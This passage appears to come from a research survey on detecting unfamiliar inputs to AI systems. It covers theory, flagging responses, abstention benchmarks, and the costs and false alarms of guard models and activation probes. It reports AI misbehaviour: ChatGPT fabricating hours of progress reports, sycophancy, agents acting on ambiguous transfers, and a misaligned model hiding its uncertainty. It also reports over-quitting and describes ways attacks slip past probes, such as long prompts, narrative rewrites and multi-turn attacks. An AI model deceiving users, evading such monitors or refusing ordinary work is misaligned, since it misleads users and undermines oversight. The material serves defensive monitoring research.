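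In the bell-curve example, suppose the unfamiliar points could be centred on either 2 or −2. The familiar examples are the same in both cases, so they give no information about which is true. Ranking points from left to right gives an AUROC of 0.921 in the first case but 0.079 in the second. Ranking by distance from 0 gives 0.855 in both, and no detector has a higher average across the two. Any algorithm that learns only from familiar examples therefore falls at least 0.066 short of the best AUROC in one of the cases, however many examples it has.

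Even if overlap is forbidden, Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text technically meets this condition, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. But an algorithm that assumes nothing about how texts resemble each other would need roughly as many examples as there are possible texts, so the guarantee has no practical value here.

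Other restrictions are more useful. According to the theory, detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability from non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard under which the rate of learning can vary from case to case, and show that several negative results become positive under the weaker standard. Detection is still not learnable in the example with two bell curves, where no amount of familiar data is enough.

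Every detector that works depends on an assumption about what "different" will look like. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends finding out which assumptions or extra data let people draw better conclusions than an algorithm, then giving the algorithm that information. For instance, people expect the coin in CoinRun to matter because they have seen other games, but an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the wall has no such background.

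Assumptions about how inputs change naturally are also not enough when someone is trying to evade the detector. Results on fixed test sets overstate how well it protects against people who adapt to it.

### Do large pretrained models avoid these problems?

Most of these experiments use small agents and classifiers trained on a narrow task. A large pretrained model was trained on data about coins, dogs, house numbers and much else, so its activations should represent far more of what might change in an unfamiliar input.

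Li and colleagues tested this reply with twelve image models, up to the very large DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which was trained on internet-scale image data. Larger size and broader training helped considerably. The next table compares the smallest classifier with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, using the highest raw output as the score and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Model | New kinds of object accepted as familiar | Textures accepted as familiar |
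|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 44.8% | 34.4% |

Even the large model missed over a third of the textures and nearly half of the new objects. On the new objects, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95, so some of the relevant differences were either missing from the activations or not available to a linear classifier. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every size, and choosing directions with knowledge of the unfamiliar images again closed much of the gap. Larger models therefore reduce the problem of missing information more than the problem of choosing which differences to look for.

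Some of the improvement may also come from models having been pretrained on the "unfamiliar" images. In a wider comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply among models whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the new objects came, while accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. Such overlap contaminates image benchmarks, but it could help with alignment, because a language model pretrained on text about blackmail can represent it even if alignment training never covered it. The advantage would be smaller for situations that are also missing from pretraining, such as those involving a newly invented tool.

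In MOOD, distances based on the pretrained model's activations barely improved recall, which suggests that a broad representation is not enough for language models either.

The probabilities that large language models assign to their answers do give some useful information about their errors. Plaut and collaborators gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability of each model's chosen answer. Correct answers tended to have higher probabilities, especially in more capable models. This held even after fine-tuning for chat, although the probabilities then no longer matched how often the answers were right. But every question had one correct answer, and the experiment didn't test whether the probabilities could identify unfamiliar questions. A low probability may reveal that a model is uncertain about a fact, but it is less likely to reveal that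 the model is confidently pursuing the wrong goal, as the agent in CoinRun did.

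## What should a model or system do after an input is flagged?

Flagging an input is useful only if the system then does something better than continuing as normal. The system has six main options, each safe in some circumstances and harmful in others.

| Response | Suitable when | Risky when |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the task | Work has not begun, and the user can wait or go elsewhere | Someone urgently needs the help |
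| Ask the user | The user knows the answer and bears most of the risk | The user is the source of the danger |
| Pause | The current state is stable, and someone will come back to it | A half-finished job does damage while it waits |
| Continue with fewer permissions | The danger lies in actions, such as payments or deletions | The words do the harm, as with bad medical advice |
| Pass the case to a stronger monitor or a person | There is time for a review | The reviewer has the same blind spot, or a queue builds up |
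| Proceed and log | Mistakes are small, and someone can undo them | A single mistake is permanent |

An assistant can ask the user too few questions or too many. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes both faults in ChatGPT. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, which could mean either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows, and the user lost all their data. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue when it should have taken the obvious next step. Asking also doesn't protect against a dishonest user, such as the founder who wanted GPT-5.5 to hide a payment from investors.

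An agent with fewer permissions can often still do most of a job safely. Guidance from Apache Magpie, an open-source project, describes an agent that sorts reported issues overnight but only proposes labels, so a person still makes any changes. A second agent can also do the checking. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* explains that the Auto-review feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex leaves final approval of borderline cases to a separate reviewer agent. If both agents run on the same model, though, the reviewer may well miss what the first agent missed.

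### Doing nothing can do harm

Declining or pausing can also cause harm, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns against treating an unhelpful response as "automatically safe". Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database, and a detector flags an unfamiliar error halfway through. If the agent stops there, some customers exist only in the old database and others only in the new one, so the website may reject logins or lose orders. If it continues, it may spread the error to every record. The best response may be to undo the last batch, point the website back at the old database, and ask for instructions. This is possible only if the agent has kept the old records, so someone has to plan for a safe stop before the job begins.

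Driverless taxis had a version of this problem during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually had the fleet pull over and park.

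Stopping to ask is a sensible rule for one car, but it worked badly here because a single event made many cars unsure at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Language model agents could have the same problem if a popular tool began returning a new error message and thousands of agents paused within a minute.

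### When is it worth asking?

Suppose a serious error would lose 1,000 units of value and asking a person would lose 5. If asking always prevents the error, it is worthwhile when 1,000p > 5, where p is the probability of an error, so the threshold is 0.5%. If the person would notice only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 5/800, or about 0.63%. If the person would notice every error but a backlog raises the loss from asking to 50, the threshold is 5%.

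The threshold also depends on the system's other options. Suppose that working with fewer permissions causes an efficiency loss of 1 and removes 90% of the expected harm.

| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and log | 1,000p | p is below about 0.11% |
| Continue with fewer permissions | 1 + 100p | p is between about 0.11% and 4% |
| Ask | 5 | p is above 4% |

Asking now pays only above 4%, because a cheaper precaution covers the smaller risks.

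Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should weigh similar factors, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it affects. The constitution also says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. By the arithmetic above, that makes sense if the harm is at least a million times as bad as a refusal.

All of this requires a probability of failure, which an unfamiliarity score doesn't provide. A Mahalanobis distance of 95 could mean a 50% chance of failure or almost none. Knowing a detector's error rates isn't enough to calculate the probability either, because it also depends on how common failures are. The next table uses the original threshold of 0.5% and the detector from the first section, which catches 40% of failures and flags 1% of harmless conversations.

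| Failures per 10,000 conversations | Failure rate if flagged | Failure rate if not flagged | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.8% | 0.61% | Ask every time |
| 10 | 3.8% | 0.06% | Ask only when flagged |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.006% | Never ask |

The detector affects the decision only when there are 10 failures. With 100 failures, a question is justified whether or not the conversation is flagged, because even unflagged conversations are risky enough. With one failure, the risk is too low to justify a question even in flagged conversations.

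A developer can estimate these rates by having people label a sample of conversations. But the estimate is based on past traffic, and the model may fail far more or less often on the next unfamiliar kind of input.

### What can theory guarantee about asking for help?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses an assumption to connect distance to risk. In each of T rounds, an agent receives an input and either takes an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

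The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of the chances in each round. An agent that is 99.9% safe per round has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, so a low average error rate is not enough. Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds minus the agent's. They want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to shrink to zero as T grows.

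The assumption that connects distance to risk is called local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe on x, then for any two inputs

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If L is 0.02 and the earlier situation is 0.5 away, copying adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

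Plaut and colleagues prove that this is not enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. One such case has inputs in 10,000 sections, with a coin toss deciding which of two actions is safe in each, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 90% of the sections. With L = 1, each wrong guess adds an average catastrophe risk of only one in 40,000, but after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

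The mentor's behaviour therefore has to follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance", where only the distance is unknown. For some classes, they also need to assume inputs do not concentrate too heavily in a tiny region.

Their algorithm then works as follows:

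1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor regardless of the input. It lowers the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and that policy proposes an action.
3. The agent looks for the nearest recorded input on which the mentor took *the proposed action*. If none is close enough, it asks. If one is, it acts.

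The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question go to zero.

Unlike most of the detectors described so far, the distance check depends on what the agent is about to do. For example, if an assistant's tool call fails and the mentor has admitted such failures before, admitting this one has a close precedent. Falsely claiming success has no close precedent, because the mentor has only announced success after calls that worked. Adding honest error reports to the records would therefore not make the lie look familiar, as it might with a detector that scores the whole text. To use the check, however, someone would first have to sort the assistant's free-form replies into distinct actions.

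The guarantee also depends on the representation. If the representation leaves out information needed to choose the right action, as the CoinRun agent's activations probably left out the coin, two situations that call for different actions can be at distance zero. In that case, no value of L satisfies the assumption.

Progress is also very slow when inputs have many dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions. With one dimension, a million times as many rounds cuts the bound by a factor of ten. The same increase cuts it by 28% with 10 dimensions, and by about 0.3% with the 1,024 dimensions of a typical text embedding. The theorem shows that an agent can safely become self-sufficient in principle, but it gives no practical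 assurance about a language model.

### When there is no one to ask

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that must either follow its existing policy or abstain (do nothing). Abstaining always earns a reward of 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on the most familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that input.

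Some caution is provably necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough, an agent that always tries the policy on its first input can have an infinite expected loss. But caution can't help when every input is far away. Suppose all T inputs are at distance T. The policy might earn 1 every time or lose about L × T every time, and the agent can find out which only by trying it. A single attempt could lose as much as L times the total the agent might earn, while never trying could mean missing that whole total.

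Between these extremes, the agent can use a trusted region around the familiar input, with a radius of ln T. It always abstains outside this region. Inside, it divides the space into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results show that the policy does harm there, then abstains in that cube permanently. For a million rounds the radius is about 13.8, so with L = 1 a single mistake reduces the total payoff by little more than 14, while the total can reach a million. Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per round goes to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, although convergence is again very slow when inputs have many dimensions.

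The agent still learns by making mistakes inside the trusted region. A developer might accept such mistakes in formatting, but would not want an assistant to learn by trial and error that misleading people is harmful. The proof also assumes that the agent knows L and that inputs do not drift over time, which Liaw and Plaut acknowledge may not hold in practice.

For the database migration, the main problem is the assumption that abstaining always earns 0. If stopping halfway earns -20, it is worse than the worst mistake in the trusted region.

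### Telling agents that they can quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention in language model agents on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The users mean no harm, but their instructions leave out something important, and the simulation is designed to make the agent fail.

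Twelve models did the tasks under each of three prompts, counting one model with and without extended reasoning as two. The standard prompt did not mention quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences for any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely, but forbade quitting when a clearly safe action was available.

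In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent sends the money to the first one. When merely allowed to quit, it notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. With the detailed instructions, it stops and asks which address to use.

Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 and left helpfulness almost unchanged. The detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows the effect of the detailed instructions on some of the models.

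| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | +0.67 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | +0.29 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Average of all 12 | 25% | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The small average loss of helpfulness understates the loss among the six proprietary models, which gained the most safety. Their helpfulness fell by 0.10. The open models, most of which rarely quit, became slightly more helpful, which brought the average closer to zero.

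Part of the safety gain follows from the scoring, since an agent that quit every task immediately would make no risky tool calls and get a perfect 3. Helpfulness is a better test of the option to quit, but most of the models' helpfulness scores were already too low to fall much. Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 1.05 out of 3 without the option to quit, which corresponds to a small chance of completing the task.

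The benchmark also contains only tasks with a hidden danger. Bonagiri and colleagues did not measure how often the instructions make an agent abandon ordinary work, and a model that quits 72% of risky tasks might also quit many safe ones. Still, the instructions are easy to add, and the Bitcoin example shows that an agent can notice a problem and still need to be told to act on it. The experiment used no OOD detector, and the agent judged for itself when to stop. Bonagiri and colleagues regard quitting as a crude first step and suggest training agents to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

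### Would a misaligned model ask?

If a model pursues its own aims and expects a person to say no, it has a reason to hide its uncertainty, report that it is confident and carry on. Plaut accepts that a misaligned model would probably do this, but replies that asking for help is meant to be part of alignment training, not a way to catch misbehaviour after release. The aim is to produce an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and so has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it learn what it should do.

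This is a fair reply if the model's training has worked, but the willingness to ask also comes from training and could have gaps in coverage like any other behaviour. The model might then fail to ask in the unfamiliar situations where asking matters most. For actions such as wiring money, it is safer for the surrounding software to require approval whether or not the model reports any doubt.

### Using flagged cases to widen coverage

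Developers can also use flagged cases to improve the system. After the blackout, Waymo began an update to give its cars more context about regional power cuts. For language models, Yang and colleagues automated this kind of update in AdaptiveGuard, described earlier. When a prompt is far from both the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one, AdaptiveGuard flags it and fine-tunes its guard model on it. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small number of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

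The guard model has only 137 million parameters. To test the detector, Yang and colleagues rewrote unsafe prompts using ten jailbreak methods and mixed the 1,050 results with 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although the researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of the training data. Training had also included 17,176 other jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar input, so the test jailbreaks were not entirely new to the detector.

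The researchers updated the guard model on flagged prompts of one jailbreak type at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for the much larger LlamaGuard. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, stayed at about 85% on ordinary prompts. Updating all the parameters instead of using LoRA reduced this to 80%.

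However, Yang and colleagues used only correctly flagged jailbreaks for the updates, not false alarms, and the test contained no benign novel inputs. If two examples can teach the guard model to block a new kind of attack, two wrongly labelled ones might teach it to block a new kind of harmless request. For example, if a burst of harmless questions in Swahili were flagged, the guard model could learn to reject all requests in Swahili.

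Someone therefore has to judge flagged cases before the system learns from them. The developer can then add confirmed harmless cases to the detector's reference set, as happened with the 20 Swahili conversations in MOOD, and train the guard model on confirmed failures. Neither step changes how the assistant behaves. To widen the assistant's coverage, the developer has to add the failures to its alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that examples which explain why a response is right will help more than plain corrections.

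### Finding failures that no detector flagged

This process misses failures that never trigger a flag, such as a bad answer to a familiar question. OpenAI looks for these in users' reactions. Sheahan describes reasoning models that read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. Without being told which kinds of failure to look for, the models search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, work out whether ChatGPT caused it, and group similar cases.

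Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The deleted spreadsheet was one case. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and gave the user invented progress reports for hours. The method also picked up known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. On a test set with expert labels, GPT-5 identified real failures more accurately than the older o3 and o1, so this kind of search should improve as models improve.

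A doubled rate is only a weak clue if violations are rare. If they occur in 1% of other conversations, for example, about 98% of those with a worsening mood contain none, and the model that makes the diagnosis has to rule these out. The diagnosis also comes after the harm is done, and the search depends on someone being unhappy. In one case, ChatGPT had helped a user rewrite pleas for money that looked like a possible romance scam. The search flagged the conversation because the user mentioned their own distress in those messages, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". A user who enjoys flattery gives no such signal, so the method could easily miss the extreme sycophancy in MOOD.

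## What does it cost to run a detector?

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them contain a serious failure. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate flags about 100,000 harmless conversations. At the average recall that Feng and colleagues measured in MOOD, a guard model catches about 39 of the 100 failures alone and about 46 with both OOD detectors. Either way, reviewers read more than 2,000 harmless conversations for every failure they find. At two minutes per conversation, reviewing one day's flags would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

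On familiar traffic, the seven extra failures add no reviews, because both monitors flag the same 1% of harmless conversations. Extra reviews appear when the traffic changes. The table compares the guard model with and without Mahalanobis distance, assuming that 2% of conversations are harmless but in a language missing from the reference set, and that the monitors respond to them as they did to Swahili in MOOD.

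| Monitor | Failures caught | Daily false alarms, familiar languages | Daily false alarms, new language | Extra alarms per extra failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 39 | 98,000 | 0 | – |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 45 | 98,000 | about 197,000 | about 33,000 |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 examples of the language | 45 | 98,000 | about 15,000 | about 2,500 |

With the 20 examples, each extra failure caught adds about as many alarms as the guard model raises, on average, per failure it catches. Without them, each adds 13 times as many. Real traffic probably contains many small groups like this one, and someone has to find and check each of them.

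*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how one company weighed false alarms against missed failures. The team trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. They set the thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false positive rate on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as the share of attacks missed. One percentage point of false positives was therefore as bad as ten points of missed attacks. In the example above, this weighting treats 100,000 false alarms as equal to 10 missed failures, or 10,000 false alarms per failure.

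By this standard, raising the guard model's false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% is borderline, since it adds 50,000 alarms and catches about five more failures. Going from 1% to 2% is not worth it, since it adds 100,000 alarms to catch about five more. A developer might accept more alarms per failure caught if the failures cause more harm.

A team that can review only 1,000 conversations a day needs a false positive rate of about 0.01%. MOOD is too small to measure how well a monitor would work at that rate, because on average only about 0.2 of its 2,160 harmless test conversations would score above the threshold. A developer would need a million harmless conversations for about 100 to score above it.

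### Who gets the false alarms?

In the example, the 2% of traffic in the new language produces two thirds of the false alarms before anyone adds the 20 examples. If flags are independent, someone who has ten conversations a week in that language still has about a 55% chance of at least one flag that week after the examples are added, compared with about 10% for other users.

People with unusual but legitimate work have a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues tested harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. When they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a monitor, it flagged 14% of these questions but only 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts. The probe they selected for further tests flagged 6.7% of the security questions and 0.7% of the coding prompts. The difference is partly deliberate, because their weighted sum gives false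 alarms on security questions one twenty-fifth the weight of those on ordinary requests. This protects most users from false alarms but allows more of them for people who defend computer systems.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, found a similar spread. At Reflection AI, they built the Iris Cyber Probe to monitor the company's model Beam, and set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. With those thresholds, the probe flagged 0.6% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of coding work, 6.9% in deployment, and about 19% in sessions from the security-testing company Gray Swan, though the last figure is very uncertain.

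### What does the computation cost?

Some detectors add almost no computation, while others require running another language model. A guard model with nine billion parameters performs about 18 billion operations per token, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. Once that model has run, computing Mahalanobis distance from 4,096 activations takes about 34 million more operations per conversation, or 0.2% of the computation for a single token. Perplexity requires a second model to process the whole conversation, and an ensemble of five guard models requires all five to process it. In MOOD, adding perplexity to the guard model and Mahalanobis distance roughly doubled the computation and raised recall by less than one percentage point.

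T3, the detector fitted only to safe prompts, uses three separate encoders. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, so that it could stop a harmful response midway. In vLLM, worker processes generate the text while a mostly idle main process handles requests. T3 runs in the main process and scores responses that are due for a check in batches while the workers continue. With a check every 20 tokens and batches of 32, the overhead on one Nvidia H200 GPU was 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. Scoring responses only after they were finished took 60 to 155 milliseconds, with batches of up to 64.

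Long responses may take more compute to check. The published code stores the whole response so far. A 1,000-token response requires 50 checks, and if each check embeds all the stored text, each encoder processes 25,500 tokens in total.

A detector can avoid this by reading activations that the assistant has already computed. The Gemini and Iris probes do this with little compute, although both are supervised classifiers rather than OOD detectors. The Iris probe has about 350,000 parameters and needs roughly 700,000 operations per token, whereas Beam, with 23 billion active parameters, needs about 46 billion. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their Gemini probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor.

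The server also has to move activations to the probe and wait for the scores. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect on Beam with 64 simultaneous users, releasing each token only after its score arrived.

| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU with Beam | Probe has its own GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of output | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time to complete a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

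The 0.6% loss does not account for the fifth GPU. When that GPU is included, output per GPU falls by about 20%, so sharing GPUs is much cheaper unless one extra GPU can serve several copies of the model, which the researchers did not test. However, sharing raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Sending only doubtful cases to an expensive monitor

Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of a service. A two-stage system, or cascade, lowers the bill by running a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only when the first is unsure. Their cascade has two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the request passes, and if it is above the higher one, the system flags the request. Between the two, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides. The average cost per request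 is

c₁ + r c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive monitors and r is the share of requests that reach the second stage.

When 8% of requests went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either Flash (2.04%) or the probe (2.64%) alone, although the margins of error were wide. This is possible because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. Sending more requests to Flash made the results worse.

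The researchers put the cost of the cascade at about one fiftieth of using Flash for everything. If all requests cost the same, the formula gives about one twelfth when 8% of requests reach Flash, and about one thirty-third at the 3% or so mentioned in their appendix. The saving is large on any of these figures. The researchers' figure may be lower because the requests that reached Flash were shorter than average.

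A more expensive monitor isn't always more accurate. At the 5% setting, the Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agent sessions, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model, caught 72.7%. But the probe flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%), and its training labels came from the same process as the test labels. On isolated requests, all three general-purpose models that Alfano and colleagues tested did better than the probe over the range of false positive rates below 10%.

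A very high score from a misuse probe is strong evidence of misuse, but a very high Mahalanobis distance may only mean that the user writes in Swahili. A cascade that starts with an unfamiliarity score such as Mahalanobis distance should therefore send every input above the lower threshold to the second stage, even those with very high scores.

Suppose the detector in the opening example passes on the strangest 3% of conversations, including 60 of the 100 failures. A language model then checks these as a second stage, clearing 99% of the harmless ones and recognising 80% of the failures. The language model reads 300,000 conversations instead of 10 million. People review about 3,000 harmless conversations to find 48 failures, or about 60 per failure instead of more than 2,000. However, the other 40 failures never reach the second stage, so improving it would not catch them. A new language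 that made up 2% of traffic would also increase the second stage's workload by about two thirds.

### Do cheap monitors keep working when the inputs change?

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden among whole code repositories. A standard attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of these long ones. Such a probe gives each token a value v and a weight eˢ, and its score is the weighted average of the values. This is cheap to compute during a conversation because the system only has to update two sums,

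Nₙ = Nₙ₋₁ + e^(sₙ) vₙ and Dₙ = Dₙ₋₁ + e^(sₙ),

and divide the first by the second.

A long prompt can dilute this average. If each token of a 20-token request for an attack has 1,000 times the weight of a token of ordinary code, the request receives about 95% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but about 2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the maximum over tokens prevents this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger an alarm. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training the standard probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive, partly because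 the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

The new design did not solve other kinds of shift. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives. Flash missed only 14% and 21%, but it cost much more to run.

Alfano and colleagues studied how the source of the training data affects their probe. They measured AUROC only over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance. A probe trained on sessions from their own automated attack generator scored 0.937 on new sessions from that generator but 0.698 on sessions from deployment and outside vendors. When they trained it on a mixture of all these sources, with about the same number of labelled passages, its score on the deployment and vendor sessions rose to 0.836, and its score on the generator's sessions fell only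 to 0.930. A probe trained on sessions in which a language model invented the tools' replies worked almost as well on sessions with real tools.

Covering so many situations takes a lot of labelling. The full Iris probe was trained on about a million labelled passages, and its accuracy was still improving with more data. A language model labelled each passage by working through a series of policy questions. A detector fitted only to safe conversations avoids much of this labelling, but someone still has to check that those conversations are safe.

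### Reviewing conversations and refitting the detector

Reviewers can work faster if they judge groups of similar cases instead of one conversation at a time. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool that groups the behaviour of AI agents for human reviewers, cut review effort by a factor of 6 to 23. If grouping saved as much on 100,000 daily flags, the remaining work would equal about 4,000 to 17,000 individual reviews a day. Grouping should work well for false alarms with an obvious shared cause, such as a new language. It is riskier when a failure closely resembles harmless cases. For example, a reviewer might clear a dishonest report of a tool error along with a group of honest ones.

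Updating the assistant adds work because a detector that reads its activations is fitted to one model. After an update, the developer has to run the reference conversations through the new model, refit the detector and reset its thresholds. The developer can reuse the text. Alfano and colleagues obtained their activations by running recorded conversations through Beam, including some that other models had generated. Their training set contains 2.1 billion tokens, so the activations from the one layer that the probe reads would fill about 22 terabytes at two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing single-layer activations on disk, which makes it much faster to try new designs. They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

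Detectors that use a separate encoder or a guard model's activations can keep working after the assistant is updated, without refitting. If they score responses, though, the new model's style may differ from that of the responses they were fitted on. The Iris experiments suggest that the resulting loss can be modest. A probe trained on sessions generated by DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897 on Beam's sessions, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's own. There was no loss when a probe trained on Beam's sessions was tested on DeepSeek's.

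The need to refit can conflict with privacy. A fitted Mahalanobis distance detector needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, so the developer could delete the reference conversations, but refitting the detector to a new model's activations would then require a new set. Nearest-neighbour methods have to keep a representation of every reference example even without refitting. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the user traffic in their datasets, which reduces the risk, although a very unusual conversation might still identify someone.

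Human review intrudes on the privacy of far more people. In the opening example, reviewers read about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, and until the developer adds the 20 examples, they read nearly every conversation in the missing language. A second automated stage would reduce this intrusion by clearing most of these conversations before a person saw them.

### How long can the user wait?

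A probe can delay a response by a fraction of a second, and a second-stage language model adds processing time for the cases it receives. Human review may take hours, so the system must either hold the response or release it before anyone has checked it. Batching can also delay checks. T3 sometimes postpones a check until enough responses are ready, and harmful text may reach the user in the meantime.

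A detector can catch some failures before the model begins to answer. Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 successful attacks on Beam through their probe. It flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during the answer, but missed 87. Checking each request before releasing any of the answer would have stopped 91% of these attacks, although the attacker had no feedback from the probe and so could not adapt to it. When only the response is unusual, as in MOOD's sycophancy set, the system has to hold back at least part of the answer while the detector checks it.
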